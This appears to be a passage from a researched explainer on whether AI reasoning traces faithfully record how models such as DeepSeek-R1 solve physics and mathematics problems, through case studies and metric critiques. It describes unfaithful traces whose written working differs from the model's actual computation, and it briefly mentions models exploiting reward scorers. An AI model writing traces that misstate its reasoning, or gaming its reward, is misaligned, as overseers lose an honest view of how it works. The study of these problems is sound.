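# Do the reasoning traces of AI models show how they solve physics problems?

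## What a reasoning trace is, and what would make it faithful

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or simply a trace, before it gives its final answer. In a trace for a physics problem, the model often restates the question, picks a law, puts in numbers, and checks a sign, much as a physicist would in rough notes. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1, in 2024 and kept its traces private. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose traces anyone can read, and researchers began to study them closely. Their central question is whether the trace records how the model reached its answer. A trace can lead to the right answer, and contain a derivation that a physicist would accept, without doing so.

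### How a model writes a trace

Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of one. The model runs the question and everything written so far through a fixed stack of layers and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A reasoning model writes its trace this way, then a marker that ends the trace, then the answer. OpenAI tells developers to expect between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

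Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass through a model's layers has a fixed depth, so it cannot run for longer when a problem is harder. But a model that writes down a partial result can read it on the next pass, use it to choose the next step, and continue until it has finished. The trace is therefore part of the computation, because later tokens depend on it.

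The trace also records very little of the computation that produces it. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to compute each token, which is a word or part of one. Only the token appears in the trace, which need not include anything else the model computed along the way.

### What training pays for

DeepSeek published its training recipe in unusual detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a first model, R1-Zero, which learned by trial and error from a simple score:

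Reward_rule = Reward_acc + Reward_format

The accuracy term depends on whether the final answer is correct. The format term pays for layout, in particular for putting the trace between the right pair of markers. The two terms have equal weight. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the training procedure compared each attempt's reward, r, with those of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

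Training made attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and all 16 have the right layout, each correct attempt gets an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each trace therefore becomes more or less likely depending on its final answer, so a sound derivation gets the same A as one that reaches the right answer because two errors happen to cancel.

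This could happen even more easily with the physics questions. The training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, of which 15.5% (about 3,400) were physics. Each had four to eight options, and the reward depended only on the option chosen, so a lucky guess received the full reward. Guo and colleagues chose not to have a neural network score the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such scorers during long training.

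The released model, DeepSeek-R1, was also rewarded for keeping its trace in one language, giving answers that people prefer, and producing harmless output. None of these rewards measures whether the trace matches the computation. R1's training began with traces from R1-Zero that annotators had rewritten in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues say they chose this style mainly to improve the user's experience, and they warn that it may win "unwarranted trust". In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) add that the human-like patterns in R1's traces may be due in large part to this curation.

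R1's traces are more readable than R1-Zero's, but R1 scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions (71.5% versus 75.8%). The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the style of their traces alone.

Training on outcomes could still produce faithful traces as a by-product. If a model gets the right speed most reliably by writing down an acceleration and then using it, the reward will reinforce doing so. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that the chances of outcome training producing faithful traces are "not very high".

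Developers can reward a model for more than a correct answer. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models with four equally weighted rewards: for a correct answer, for a fixed order of sections, for references back to the facts and plan stated at the start, and for a well-judged confidence score. The reward for references comes closest to rewarding faithfulness, but it only checks whether the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" appear in the trace, which doesn't show whether the model used the facts it cites. The trained models did state more often that they had used a planted hint, so the training had some effect.

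### Useful, valid and faithful

A trace can be useful to the model, valid as a derivation, or faithful to the model's computation, and discussions of reasoning models often fail to distinguish these properties. A simple problem can show the difference, in which a block starts from rest and slides 10 metres down a frictionless 30-degree slope. Its acceleration along the slope is g sin 30° = 4.9 m/s², so v² = 2 × 4.9 × 10 = 98, and the block reaches the bottom at about 9.9 m/s.

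A trace with those lines is valid, meaning that its steps are correct and lead to the stated answer. Anyone with a textbook can check this without access to the model. The trace is useful if the model does better with it than without it, for instance because writing down 4.9 makes the next multiplication easier.

A trace is faithful if it reflects the information and steps that the model relied on. The block's final speed can also be found from energy, since the block drops 5 metres and v² = 2gh = 98 again. A model could get 9.9 m/s that way, or recall it from a near-identical exercise, and still write out the derivation from forces. That trace would be valid but unfaithful. If the model instead writes cos 30° where it needs sin 30°, it gets an acceleration of 8.5 m/s² and uses it to calculate a final speed of 13 m/s. That trace is invalid, but it may well be faithful, since the wrong cosine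 is the reason for the wrong answer.

A trace can be useful without having either of the other two properties. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace. A trace could also be faithful but of no use to the model, if the model settled on 9.9 m/s before writing anything and then accurately described how it got there.

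Nwadike and colleagues propose a practical test of faithfulness: change a step that should affect the answer and see whether the answer changes correctly. If someone replaces 4.9 with 5.9 in the trace for the block problem, the speed should rise to 10.9 m/s. If the model still answers 9.9 m/s, the trace is weak evidence of how the model computed its answer. The test is somewhat stricter than the definition, because an accurate account written after the model had reached its answer would fail.

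Researchers also define "faithful" differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a trace faithful only if its steps are also correct, so the trace with the wrong cosine would fail. Sun and colleagues require the text to include every condition that influenced the solution. The narrower sense, in which a wrong derivation can be faithful, separates errors in the physics from errors in reporting the reasoning. Because definitions differ, rates of "unfaithfulness" from different papers are often not comparable.

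### What a reader can see, and what it proves

A reader who has only the trace can notice that it skips steps, leaves ideas unfinished, or contradicts the final answer.

Every trace skips steps. A physicist who writes "a = 4.9" without showing the sine isn't misleading anyone, and even Barez and colleagues, who require completeness, don't ask for a line of text for each internal operation. An omission matters when the missing item led to the answer, but readers can't tell this from the trace alone. Researchers therefore use hint tests, in which they add a clue to the question and check whether, when the model follows the clue, its trace shows that it did.

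A faithful record of a real search would contain many abandoned ideas, meaning approaches that a trace starts and drops before finishing, even though these can look like confusion. Marjanović and colleagues print parts of a trace in which R1 counts the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. It finds the correct answer, 720, almost at once. It then tries another method and gets 240, returns to 240 much later, drops a half-formed formula in its eighteenth cycle of reconsideration, and arrives at 480 in its twentieth. The trace may show the path the computation took, or some of it may be text that only resembles checking. Marjanović and colleagues are sceptical that the repeated checks in R1's traces are a sign of the model faithfully monitoring its own progress.

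Readers can learn more when a trace contradicts itself. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and later adds 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the change. The model plainly did not use the written 16 in the sum. They class such silent corrections as unfaithful, and they have a good case for that one line. But the model may still have used the other lines, and the 16 may only be a writing error. Similarly, if a trace ends at 9.9 m/s and the model then picks the option for 13 m/s, the trace may be accurate up to that point, and the model may have erred only in matching the number to a letter.

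A tidy trace is no better evidence of how a model solved a problem than an untidy one. The derivation from forces has no dead ends and agrees with its answer, but it would read the same whether the model had used forces, used energy or recalled the answer. Some of the tidiness of R1's traces came from its developers, who kept only readable traces with correct answers when they prepared its first training examples.

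### What users get to see

Developers cannot get the raw trace from most of the leading models of 2026, according to the companies' documentation. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return nothing by default, but a developer can request a trace summary, which is a shortened version of the trace written by a different model. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and supplies a summary only on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar setting for summaries. By contrast, DeepSeek's V4 Pro returns its chain of thought in a separate field, according to the company's *Thinking Mode*. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's gpt-oss also have open traces.

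A summary of a reasoning trace reflects the summariser's choices as well as the model's. If a step is missing, the model may have left it out or the summariser may have cut it. The summariser may also leave out dead ends altogether. A summary can also be mislabelled as the trace itself. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI later told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought, but it had released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

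Many users see only requested working, the numbered steps that a model writes in its answer because someone typed "show your working". This text is separate from the trace and usually comes after it, when the model may already have its result. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers made early examples of such solutions by having another model, instructed to add no new steps, turn a finished trace into a clean write-up. Anthropic warns that several of its recent models may refuse a request to put their internal reasoning into the answer. Readers can check whether the requested working is valid, but it is poor evidence of how the model reached its result.

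### Why physics, and what GPQA Diamond contains

An outsider can check a physics trace line by line. In the block problem, g sin θ times a length correctly has the units of a speed squared. On level ground, where θ is zero, the formula correctly gives no acceleration. The version with the cosine gives a block on a level floor an acceleration of 9.8 m/s², so checking this one limiting case reveals the error. Nwadike and colleagues prefer explicit checks like these to a judge's sense of what looks plausible. The checks establish only validity, but they also let an experimenter predict clearly how the answer should change when a step changes.

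Physics may also be where step-by-step work helps most. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared subjects within GPQA Diamond and found reasoning models ahead in physics by more than 25%. It suggests this may be because many of the physics problems break down into several simpler mathematical steps, while the chemistry and biology problems seem to depend more on knowledge.

Research on traces often uses a question set called GPQA Diamond. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the parent set of 448 questions, each with four options, so guessing yields 25%. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on average. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%. The Diamond subset keeps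 198 questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* counts 86 physics questions (43%) among those 198, along with 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology. It also found that reasoning models write more on the chemistry questions, so an average over all the traces leans towards chemistry. With only 86 physics questions, each one changes the physics score by 1.2 percentage points.

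## Case reports: DeepSeek-R1 simulates a collision and a cannonball

The most direct way to study a trace is to read it beside the answer that follows. Marjanović and colleagues did this for two physics simulations by DeepSeek-R1, in a study first released in April 2025. They gave the model the first frame of a scene, drawn in keyboard characters (ASCII art), and asked for the next ten. One scene has two balls on a pool table, and the other has a cannon that has just fired a ball. R1 had to work out where each ball would go and draw it there.

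The researchers chose text characters because R1, though trained without images, can read back every character it writes. It could draft a frame in its trace, check it and correct it, and a reader could follow the corrections. They wanted to see whether R1 would work through the motion step by step in its trace, repositioning the ball each time.

In three of the five prompts, R1 had to simulate a collision on a pool table between two balls, three balls, or a small heavy ball and a big light one. In the other two, it had to simulate firing a cannon, once with the earth's gravity and once with none. For comparison, the paper used DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but answers without a trace. The paper concludes that R1's equations were usually correct and its drawings most often wrong, but it gives no count of either, so this is a judgement from reading the outputs. Over 10 generations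 per category, R1 used more than three times as many tokens on a simulation as on a drawing of a single object.

R1 did reasonably well on the two cases that the paper prints at length. It did worse on the three-ball scene, where at one point it added a fourth ball.

### The pool balls

R1 starts by numbering the lines and columns of the given frame, with the top border as line 1 and the left border as column 1. It places ball A at column 3, line 2, or (3, 2), and ball B at (15, 5). It assumes that B is at rest and that A is heading straight for it, so A must travel 12 columns right and 3 lines down. R1 looks for a whole number of frames that divides both 12 and 3. It rejects a one-frame trip because A would jump too far, and settles on three frames. This gives A a velocity of 4 columns and 1 line per frame, which takes it through (7, 3) and (11, 4) to meet B at (15, 5) in frame 3.

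When two smooth balls collide, each pushes the other along the line between their centres, so the next step is to find how much of A's velocity lies along that line. The line has the direction (12, 3) and the length √(12² + 3²) = √153. The trace computes

(4 × 12 + 1 × 3) / √153 = 51/√153

and leaves the number in that form. It simplifies to √17, or about 4.12 columns per frame, because 51² = 17 × 153. A's whole speed is also √(4² + 1²) = √17. All of A's motion is along the line of centres, so this is a head-on collision. The trace takes the balls to have equal masses and to lose no energy, in which case they exchange their velocities along that line. A stops dead and B leaves with A's old velocity, (4, 1).

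This working is valid but longer than necessary. R1 had aimed A at the centre of B, so the collision had to be head-on. R1 writes this in its trace, then reopens the question with "But wait".

R1 is less reliable on the starting positions than on the mechanics. The given table has 11 free rows and 19 free columns, but R1 counts 9 and 17. It also notes two spaces between the left border and ball A, which would put A in column 4, but then writes column 3. With A in column 4, the distance to B would be (11, 3), and no whole number of frames greater than one divides both 11 and 3. The convenient velocity of (4, 1) therefore depends on a counting error, which someone who graded only the mechanics would miss.

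According to the numbers in the trace, B leaves (15, 5) at four columns per frame. The last free column is 18, so B reaches the side wall within a frame. If it rebounds without losing speed, it should be at (17, 6) in frame 4, (13, 7) in frame 5 and (9, 8) in frame 6. A should stay at (15, 5) throughout.

R1's drawing begins as planned. A moves down one line per frame while B waits on line 5, and in frame 3 a single ball appears, with a note that the two overlap at (15, 5). In frame 4 the drawing departs from the working. The balls are now on lines 6 and 8, although A should have stopped on line 5. According to the note under the frame, A moves right and B moves down. In later notes, A crosses the table between the side walls, while B hits the bottom wall and comes back up. But as Marjanović and colleagues point out, B stays in the same place in the last seven frames of the drawing.

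The notes therefore contradict both the drawing and the printed working, in which A stops and B goes mostly to the right. But the motion they describe could follow a glancing hit, though not the head-on hit that R1 had set up. If A keeps the sideways part of its velocity, (4, 0), and B takes the downward part, (0, 1), the total momentum is still (4, 1) and the energy is unchanged, since 16 + 1 = 17. The speed in the notes is also roughly as planned, since A takes four frames to get from the right wall to the left one, which is correct for 16 columns at four columns per frame.

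A conflict in the prompt may explain the switch. Both balls were supposed to move on after the collision, but in a head-on collision between equal masses only one does. Marjanović and colleagues print only extracts of the trace, so R1 may have dealt with this conflict in a part they left out. It may equally have changed the outcome when it wrote the answer, without writing down why.

R1's trace runs to thousands of tokens but includes no draft of the ten new frames. R1 copies out only the given frame, to count its lines. The trace contains "alternatively" 48 times and "wait" 27 times, words that usually mark a change of approach or an abandoned idea in R1's writing. The tables R1 drew have ten free rows, which matches neither the given frame nor the count in the trace. Even so, its simulation was better than DeepSeek-V3's.

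### The cannonball

In the second scene, the ball has just left the muzzle. It is on line 7 of the given frame, and the ground is on line 13. R1 correctly expects a parabola followed by lower and lower bounces. It then plans the motion in terms of height above the launch point. In this plan, the ball rises to 3 in frame 2, comes down to 0 in frame 4, and bounces to 80% of its previous height.

The numbers in this plan are mostly sound. A parabola that peaks at 3 in frame 2 has a height of 2.25 in frames 1 and 3. The plan has 2, which is a fair rounding for a grid of characters. The second peak, 2.4, is 80% of the first. At the same ratio, the third should be 1.92, but it is only 0.8, perhaps because R1 had to fit it in before frame 10.

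A more serious fault in the plan is that R1 uses height 0 for both the launch point and the ground, which is six lines lower. On the same parabola, the ball would reach the real ground after about five and a half frames instead of four. A second plan, written in line numbers, corrects this by having the ball fall back past line 7 and continue down to line 13. Marjanović and colleagues report that R1 kept revising its plan frame by frame and, as with the pool balls, never drafted a frame.

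They print eight of the frames that R1 finally drew. The table sets them beside the two plans.

| Frame | First plan (height above the muzzle) | Second plan | Drawing, with R1's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | line 6 | line 7 |
| 2 | 3, peak | line 5 | line 7 |
| 3 | 2 | line 5, peak | line 5, "peak height" |
| 4 | 0, hits the ground | line 6 | line 5, "descending" |
| 5 | 1.6 | line 7 | line 7, "ground impact" |
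| 6 | 2.4, second peak | line 8, still falling | line 6, "first bounce" |
| 7 | 1.6 | falling towards line 13 | line 5, "bounce peak" |
| 8 | 0, hits the ground | falling or bouncing | line 5, "descending after bounce" |

In frame 5, R1 draws a short extra stretch of ground on line 8, just under the ball, while the real ground is still on line 13. The ball then bounces off this extra ground in mid-air. Marjanović and colleagues rightly treat it as a hallucination, but it may have come from R1's first plan, in which the ball also bounces at the height of the muzzle. The drawing follows the second plan in putting the peak in frame 3 and the return to line 7 in frame 5, but the ball then bounces where it did in the first plan. R1 may have merged the two plans. If so, this poor drawing reflects the trace rather closely, including a mistake that R1 had already corrected in the trace.

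That match could be a coincidence, and frames 1 and 2 follow neither plan, because the ball stays on line 7 when it should be climbing. The ball also moves back towards the cannon between frames 2 and 3, although both plans have it moving forward in every frame.

### Drafts in the plain drawing tasks

The same study includes drawing tasks without physics, and in most of these R1 did write drafts in its trace. It had to draw a dog, a house, a lacrosse stick and a disc golf basket, as well as six hybrids, such as a car that is half house. Marjanović and colleagues found that the last draft in the trace frequently differed from the picture R1 delivered, even when R1 presented that draft as final.

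For the car-house, for example, R1 calls one draft its final attempt, adds a chimney to it, and then delivers a different picture, with four large wheels instead of two small ones. For the lacrosse stick, it works more as a person might, developing the head, netting and shaft over eleven drafts and combining them. But the net in the delivered picture still differs in shape and texture from the one in the last draft.

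For a fish that is half airplane, R1 did deliver the draft it had labelled final. R1 introduces this draft as the version "after tweaking", but it is identical to the previous one. Similarly, the trace for a bear that is half penguin refers to "several iterations" but contains only three small fragments, and is followed by a much larger and nearly illegible picture. Phrases like these are poor evidence of what the model did. Readers can spot the mismatch here only because a draft, unlike a thought, has to be written out.

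R1 can also produce a detailed drawing without drafting it in the trace. Its trace for an elephant that is half snake includes a plan to sketch the animal step by step and test each part, but no sketch, and the answer then contains a large, detailed picture. For the dog, R1's output was nearly identical to that of DeepSeek-V3, which had no trace. Marjanović and colleagues take this to mean that both models recalled a picture from their training data, which seems the best explanation. The drafts in R1's dog trace were mostly new attempts at different dogs, so they probably contributed little to the final picture.

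R1 didn't write longer traces for more difficult pictures, either. It wrote about 7,200 characters per response for the hybrids and 9,000 for the single objects. It wrote much more only for the simulations, where the extra text consisted of equations and plans.

### Why the drawings depart from the working

One explanation is that R1 computed the drawing outside the trace. This must be true in a limited sense, since R1 wrote the new frames only in the answer. The more important question is whether R1 used the results in its trace as it drew. It very likely did for the first three pool frames, since A moves down at the planned rate and the note on the collision repeats the coordinates (15, 5). The printed working gives no sign that R1 used those results for the frames after the collision.

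Another explanation is that R1 understood the physics but could not draw it. Marjanović and colleagues raise this as a caveat to their findings. A language model writes a picture as one long string of characters, so to put a ball in column 7 it has to produce the right number of spaces first, with nothing to mark the column. *ASCIIBench* (2025), a test of how well language models understand such pictures, describes the difficulty similarly: the characters serve as visual marks instead of carrying meaning, and the layout has to be strictly regular.

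Later measurements support this caveat. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that models were much better at describing a layout drawn in characters than at drawing one from a description. When models drew layouts to answer spatial questions, the drawings showed only 12–50% of the stated relations correctly, depending on the model. Models that drew before answering also did worse than models that worked from the text alone. R1's failure to draft frames therefore seems less of a mistake, since bad drafts might have misled it.

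Difficulty with drawing could well explain why the cannonball slips backwards. It explains ball B less well, because R1 had just moved ball A down a line in each of three frames and then failed to do the same for B in seven. It can't explain the notes under the pool frames, which are in words and still contradict the printed working. It also doesn't explain the second ground, which took R1 extra work to draw.

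R1 may also have failed to carry its plan through to the answer. By the time it began the answer, it had written thousands of tokens and several versions of what should happen, and nothing in the task required it to choose one. The cannonball case fits this explanation best because it appears to mix two plans. The explanation could also fit the pool balls, if R1 worked out the glancing collision in a part of the trace that the study doesn't print. In that case, the notes would follow the trace and only the drawing would have failed.

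R1 probably used its trace for the approach of the two balls, but what it used after the collision remains unclear. Nwadike and colleagues propose a test that would help, which is to change a step in the trace. R1 had considered a velocity of (12, 3), at which A reaches B in a single frame. If someone replaced (4, 1) with (12, 3) throughout the trace, a drawing that depends on the trace should show the collision in frame 1. Marjanović and colleagues report no such test for the simulations, and they say stronger claims about faithfulness need deeper investigation.

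R1 writes equations even for scenes that a person would simply picture, so they also conclude, more boldly, that it relies too heavily on mathematics and doesn't appear to use an intuitive model of the physical world. The traces do show that R1 writes mathematics, but they leave out most of the computation, so R1 may also use another process that they don't show.

### Two cases, and newer models

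Two cases can show that an answer sometimes departs from the working before it, but not how often this happens. Marjanović and colleagues picked these two by hand from the better results of one model, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and they acknowledge that parts of their study rest on a small number of samples. Their choice probably makes R1's drawings look better than they usually were. It is unclear whether it makes the gap between trace and answer look larger or smaller.

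No one seems to have published a repeat of the pool or cannon tasks on a newer model. Marjanović and colleagues later examined Qwen3 and gpt-oss, but they used only mathematics problems. Several more recent projects have tested something similar, however.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) includes a bouncing-ball test that involves no drawing. The model has to write a program that takes a time and returns the coordinates, to two decimal places, of every ball bouncing inside polygons. A grader can compare those coordinates with the true positions, so a misplaced space isn't counted as a physics error. Because the program does the simulation, anyone can run it and see exactly how each position is calculated, which isn't possible with R1's frames. However, the program doesn't show how the model came to write it.

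*Chain of Time* (2025) has image-generation models produce the intermediate frames, roughly the step that R1 skipped. In its printed examples of a bouncing ball, the heights measured from the generated images follow a parabola, as they do in the true sequence. These models draw in pixels, so the result doesn't show that R1 would have done better by drafting the frames in text characters.

The mismatch between R1's notes and its drawings has a close parallel in *One Model, Two Physical Stories* (2026), which tests a single model, Cosmos3-Super, on the same physical scene in text and in video. In one scene, a ball bounces and the experimenters measure its rebound height in ball diameters. The model uses largely separate parameters to write text and make video, so the two may not agree. The experimenters also give the video side false descriptions, such as a rebound of 0.3 diameters where the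 physics requires 2.7. If the video depended only on the model's grasp of the physics, the false description should not affect it. R1's simulations had no control of this kind, which would have helped to separate what R1 could work out from what it copied from its own words.

Repeating the original tasks would be more informative now than in 2025, because models have become better at drawing with text characters. *PlanarBench* (2026) tests how well they draw networks of labelled points joined by lines that don't cross. Newer models score higher, and apart from OpenAI's o1, the best scores have risen almost linearly with release date. Models still make errors, most often leaving out a line between points they have placed correctly. Even so, a current model with an open trace, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, should be better at putting a ball on the right line. If its frames matched its working,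 R1's errors probably came from the drawing. If a ball that stops in the working still rolled on in the notes, poor drawing could not explain the mismatch.

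## Counts of abandoned ideas in long traces

When a trace switches from one approach to another, the model may have changed how it is reaching the answer, or it may have written "alternatively" because the word was common in its training examples and continued much as before. A single trace rarely shows which happened, and R1's collision trace did not. Since early 2025, several groups have counted these switches across thousands of traces, most of them about mathematics, and checked whether they are associated with right or wrong answers.

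### The stages of a DeepSeek-R1 trace

Marjanović and colleagues read R1's traces by hand and found that they follow a consistent order. R1 first restates the problem and what it has to find. It then breaks the problem into parts and works through to a first answer, usually in the longest stretch of the trace. In the reconstructions that follow, it reconsiders something in that first attempt and may reach a new answer. Finally, it writes that it is confident and gives its answer. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label these stages in 400 traces and inspected the labels. A hundred of the traces were on mathematics and none were on physics.

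The opening and closing stages took about the same time in every kind of task, so the reconstructions account for most of the difference in trace length. Reconstructions tend to get shorter as the trace goes on. In the occasional longer one, R1 typically breaks the problem down in a new way and works through to an answer. In the short ones, R1 either drops a new idea partway or goes back over an old one.

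Marjanović and colleagues call going back like this "rumination". In one example, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 quickly gets the answer, 3, then repeatedly rechecks what "half that much" refers to and reaches the same reading each time. In other traces it repeats whole passages word for word, and it repeats itself more on harder mathematics problems.

It's hard to see rumination as a search, because R1 isn't considering anything new. The most charitable comparison is with self-consistency, a technique in which a model solves a problem several times and takes the most common answer. But this works only if the attempts differ, and R1's are often alike. Marjanović and colleagues add that it is unclear how R1 chooses an answer when its attempts contradict each other, as they did in the seating problem. This is a serious gap in the trace as a record of R1's reasoning,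 because that choice determines the result.

In later tests on mathematics, Qwen3's traces had the same stages as R1's and were even longer, but gpt-oss wrote much shorter traces, without the repeated checks and alternative attempts. A reasoning model can evidently solve some problems without these repetitions, so R1 may produce them in large part because of its training.

### Underthinking

Work on abandoned ideas largely starts with Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* introduced the term "underthinking" for dropping a promising idea before working it out. They tested R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, on GPQA Diamond and two sets of mathematics problems. On average, wrong responses were 225% longer than right ones and contained 418% more switches between ideas. Hard problems could cause both the switching and the wrong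 answers, so they also asked whether the dropped ideas were any good.

Wang and colleagues had a language model split each response into separate "thoughts". The model looked for phrases such as "alternatively" and classified each as a real change of thought or just a turn of phrase. Two other models then read each thought, along with the problem and its correct answer, and rated their confidence that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it the top rating. When the researchers checked this method on the last thoughts of 90 responses to competition mathematics problems, it correctly classified 82.9% of the correct thoughts and 81.8% of the incorrect ones.

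By this measure, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. But the judges' error rate matters a great deal when a response has many thoughts. Suppose a response has six, all of them wrong, and the judges make their errors independently. The chance that they call at least one of the six correct is

1 − 0.818⁶ ≈ 0.70

and one QwQ response in the paper has 25 thoughts. The errors are surely not independent, since the same mistaken approach could fool the judges in the same way twice. Even so, the 70% figure is weak evidence that models often have the solution within reach.

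Wang and colleagues also calculate an underthinking score, which measures how much of each wrong response comes after its first correct thought:

ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ)

N is the number of wrong responses, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If the first correct thought ends at token 1,000 of an 8,000-token response, that response scores 1 − 1,000/8,000 = 0.875. A response with no correct thought scores 0, because it had no correct thought to abandon. A test with one response of each kind would score the average of the two, about 0.44.

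On GPQA Diamond, the score was 48.3% for QwQ and 58.8% for R1, although R1 answered more questions correctly (73.2% versus 59.6%). On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the score was higher for QwQ (65.0%) than for R1 (37.0%). These comparisons are shaky because each model is scored on a different set of wrong responses, and R1 got only about 53 of the GPQA questions and 8 of the 30 AIME problems wrong. The score also counts everything after the first correct thought as waste, even if the model later returned to that idea and then made an arithmetic error.

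### How often the approach really changes

A word such as "wait" can introduce anything from a check of one sign to a new method. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) took 1,294 passages that began with "wait" or a similar phrase from the GPQA traces of 12 reasoning models, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify each one in the context of its full trace. In 85.4% of the passages, the model was only rechecking a single calculation, fact or claim. In 12.8%, it reopened one part of the problem, such as a particular case. It gave up its overall strategy in just 1.6%, or about 21 passages. One example of this last category in Claude's instructions is a switch from a Lagrangian approach to one based on energy conservation.

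Passages that began with more tentative phrases, such as "alternatively, perhaps", were just as rarely changes of strategy. But long traces contain many such phrases. At a rate of 1.6%, the 75 uses of "alternatively" and "wait" in R1's collision trace would include about one real change of strategy. A local check can also matter if it catches a wrong sign.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, counted whole traces instead. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour, and collected more than a million traces. GPT-4o found a change of approach in about 6.3% of them. This is a cautious count, since a trace with no verbal cue, or an unclear one, went down as having no change.

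In the smallest model, traces with a change of approach were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. That gap is misleading, because changes were most common in Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing either way. In mathematics alone, the rates were 14.4% and 32.7%, and comparing traces on the same problem reduces the gap to about 8 points. There was no clear effect in the crosswords. For R1, the paper gives two conflicting rates of change on mathematics, at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another, so it is weak evidence of how often R1 changes course.

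d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that these changes are symptoms of unstable inference and not a way for the model to correct itself. The first half of this is plausible. But a model on a failing path has more reason to switch than one that is doing well, so a lower success rate doesn't show that the switch did any harm.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in science questions. For *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, they collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, on competition mathematics and all the science questions in GPQA Diamond. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the steps in abandoned branches. Among traces for the same question, those with a larger share of abandoned steps were more often wrong, in all ten models and on both tests. This share predicted errors more consistently than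 trace length did.

### Pushing models to stay, or to switch

Experiments that change how often a model switches ideas are more informative than these correlations. Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from QwQ's scores for switching words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought, which cut each word's odds about twentyfold. On GPQA Diamond, the number of switching words per response fell from 21.1 to 7.3, but accuracy rose only from 57.6% to 59.1%, or about three more correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose by 5.8 points, although the number of switching words fell only from 16.1 to 13.9.

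If most of those words had marked real changes of approach, removing two-thirds of them would probably have had a larger effect on GPQA. Some answers may have improved while others got worse, so that the effects cancelled out. QwQ may also have kept changing its approach without using the penalised words.

In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) intervened more selectively. When their software detects a phrase that signals a switch, a separate model scores the idea just dropped. If the score is high, the software rolls the trace back to before the switch and inserts a sentence that calls the idea promising and urges the model to explore it thoroughly. All five models they tested improved on all five mathematics tests. The gains were 10 to 23 points on the 2025 AIME, but at most 2 points on an easier set. Correct responses to the 2024 AIME also became shorter.

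The size of these gains is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues say they averaged scores over 32 attempts per problem, yet every SmartSwitch score on the two AIME tests matches a whole number of problems out of 30. That would be unlikely for averages and suggests one attempt per problem. Still, the results all show gains. The models could often use an idea they had dropped, once another model had picked it out as a good one.

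d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did nearly the opposite. They ran their smallest model a second time with an added prompt that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", and its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. The gains were larger where the model had been less certain in its first run, as measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. The prompt also told the model to think step by step, so the reconsidering may not deserve all the credit.

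If a model is bad at choosing when to stay with an idea and when to think again, making it do either can help. SmartSwitch used a second model to make that choice. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study, models that changed course unprompted had to make the choice themselves, and the changes brought no reliable benefit.

Feng and colleagues tested how an abandoned idea affects the rest of a trace. They took wrong mathematics traces from R1 and gpt-oss, deleted an abandoned branch, and had the model continue from that point. Deleting the last such branch raised the success rate from 9.7% to 23.8% for R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for gpt-oss. Replacing that branch with a short summary helped almost as much. The traces of gpt-oss are usually tidy, but these results show that it does abandon ideas on some problems.

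This result shows that the text of an abandoned idea affects what the model does next, which counts against the view that such ideas are decoration. A model may therefore write that it is starting afresh while the failed attempt still influences its next steps, so a trace cannot always be taken literally. However, Feng and colleagues used only traces that had ended in a wrong answer, so abandoned branches may do less harm in traces that succeed.

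### Search, habit or poor judgement

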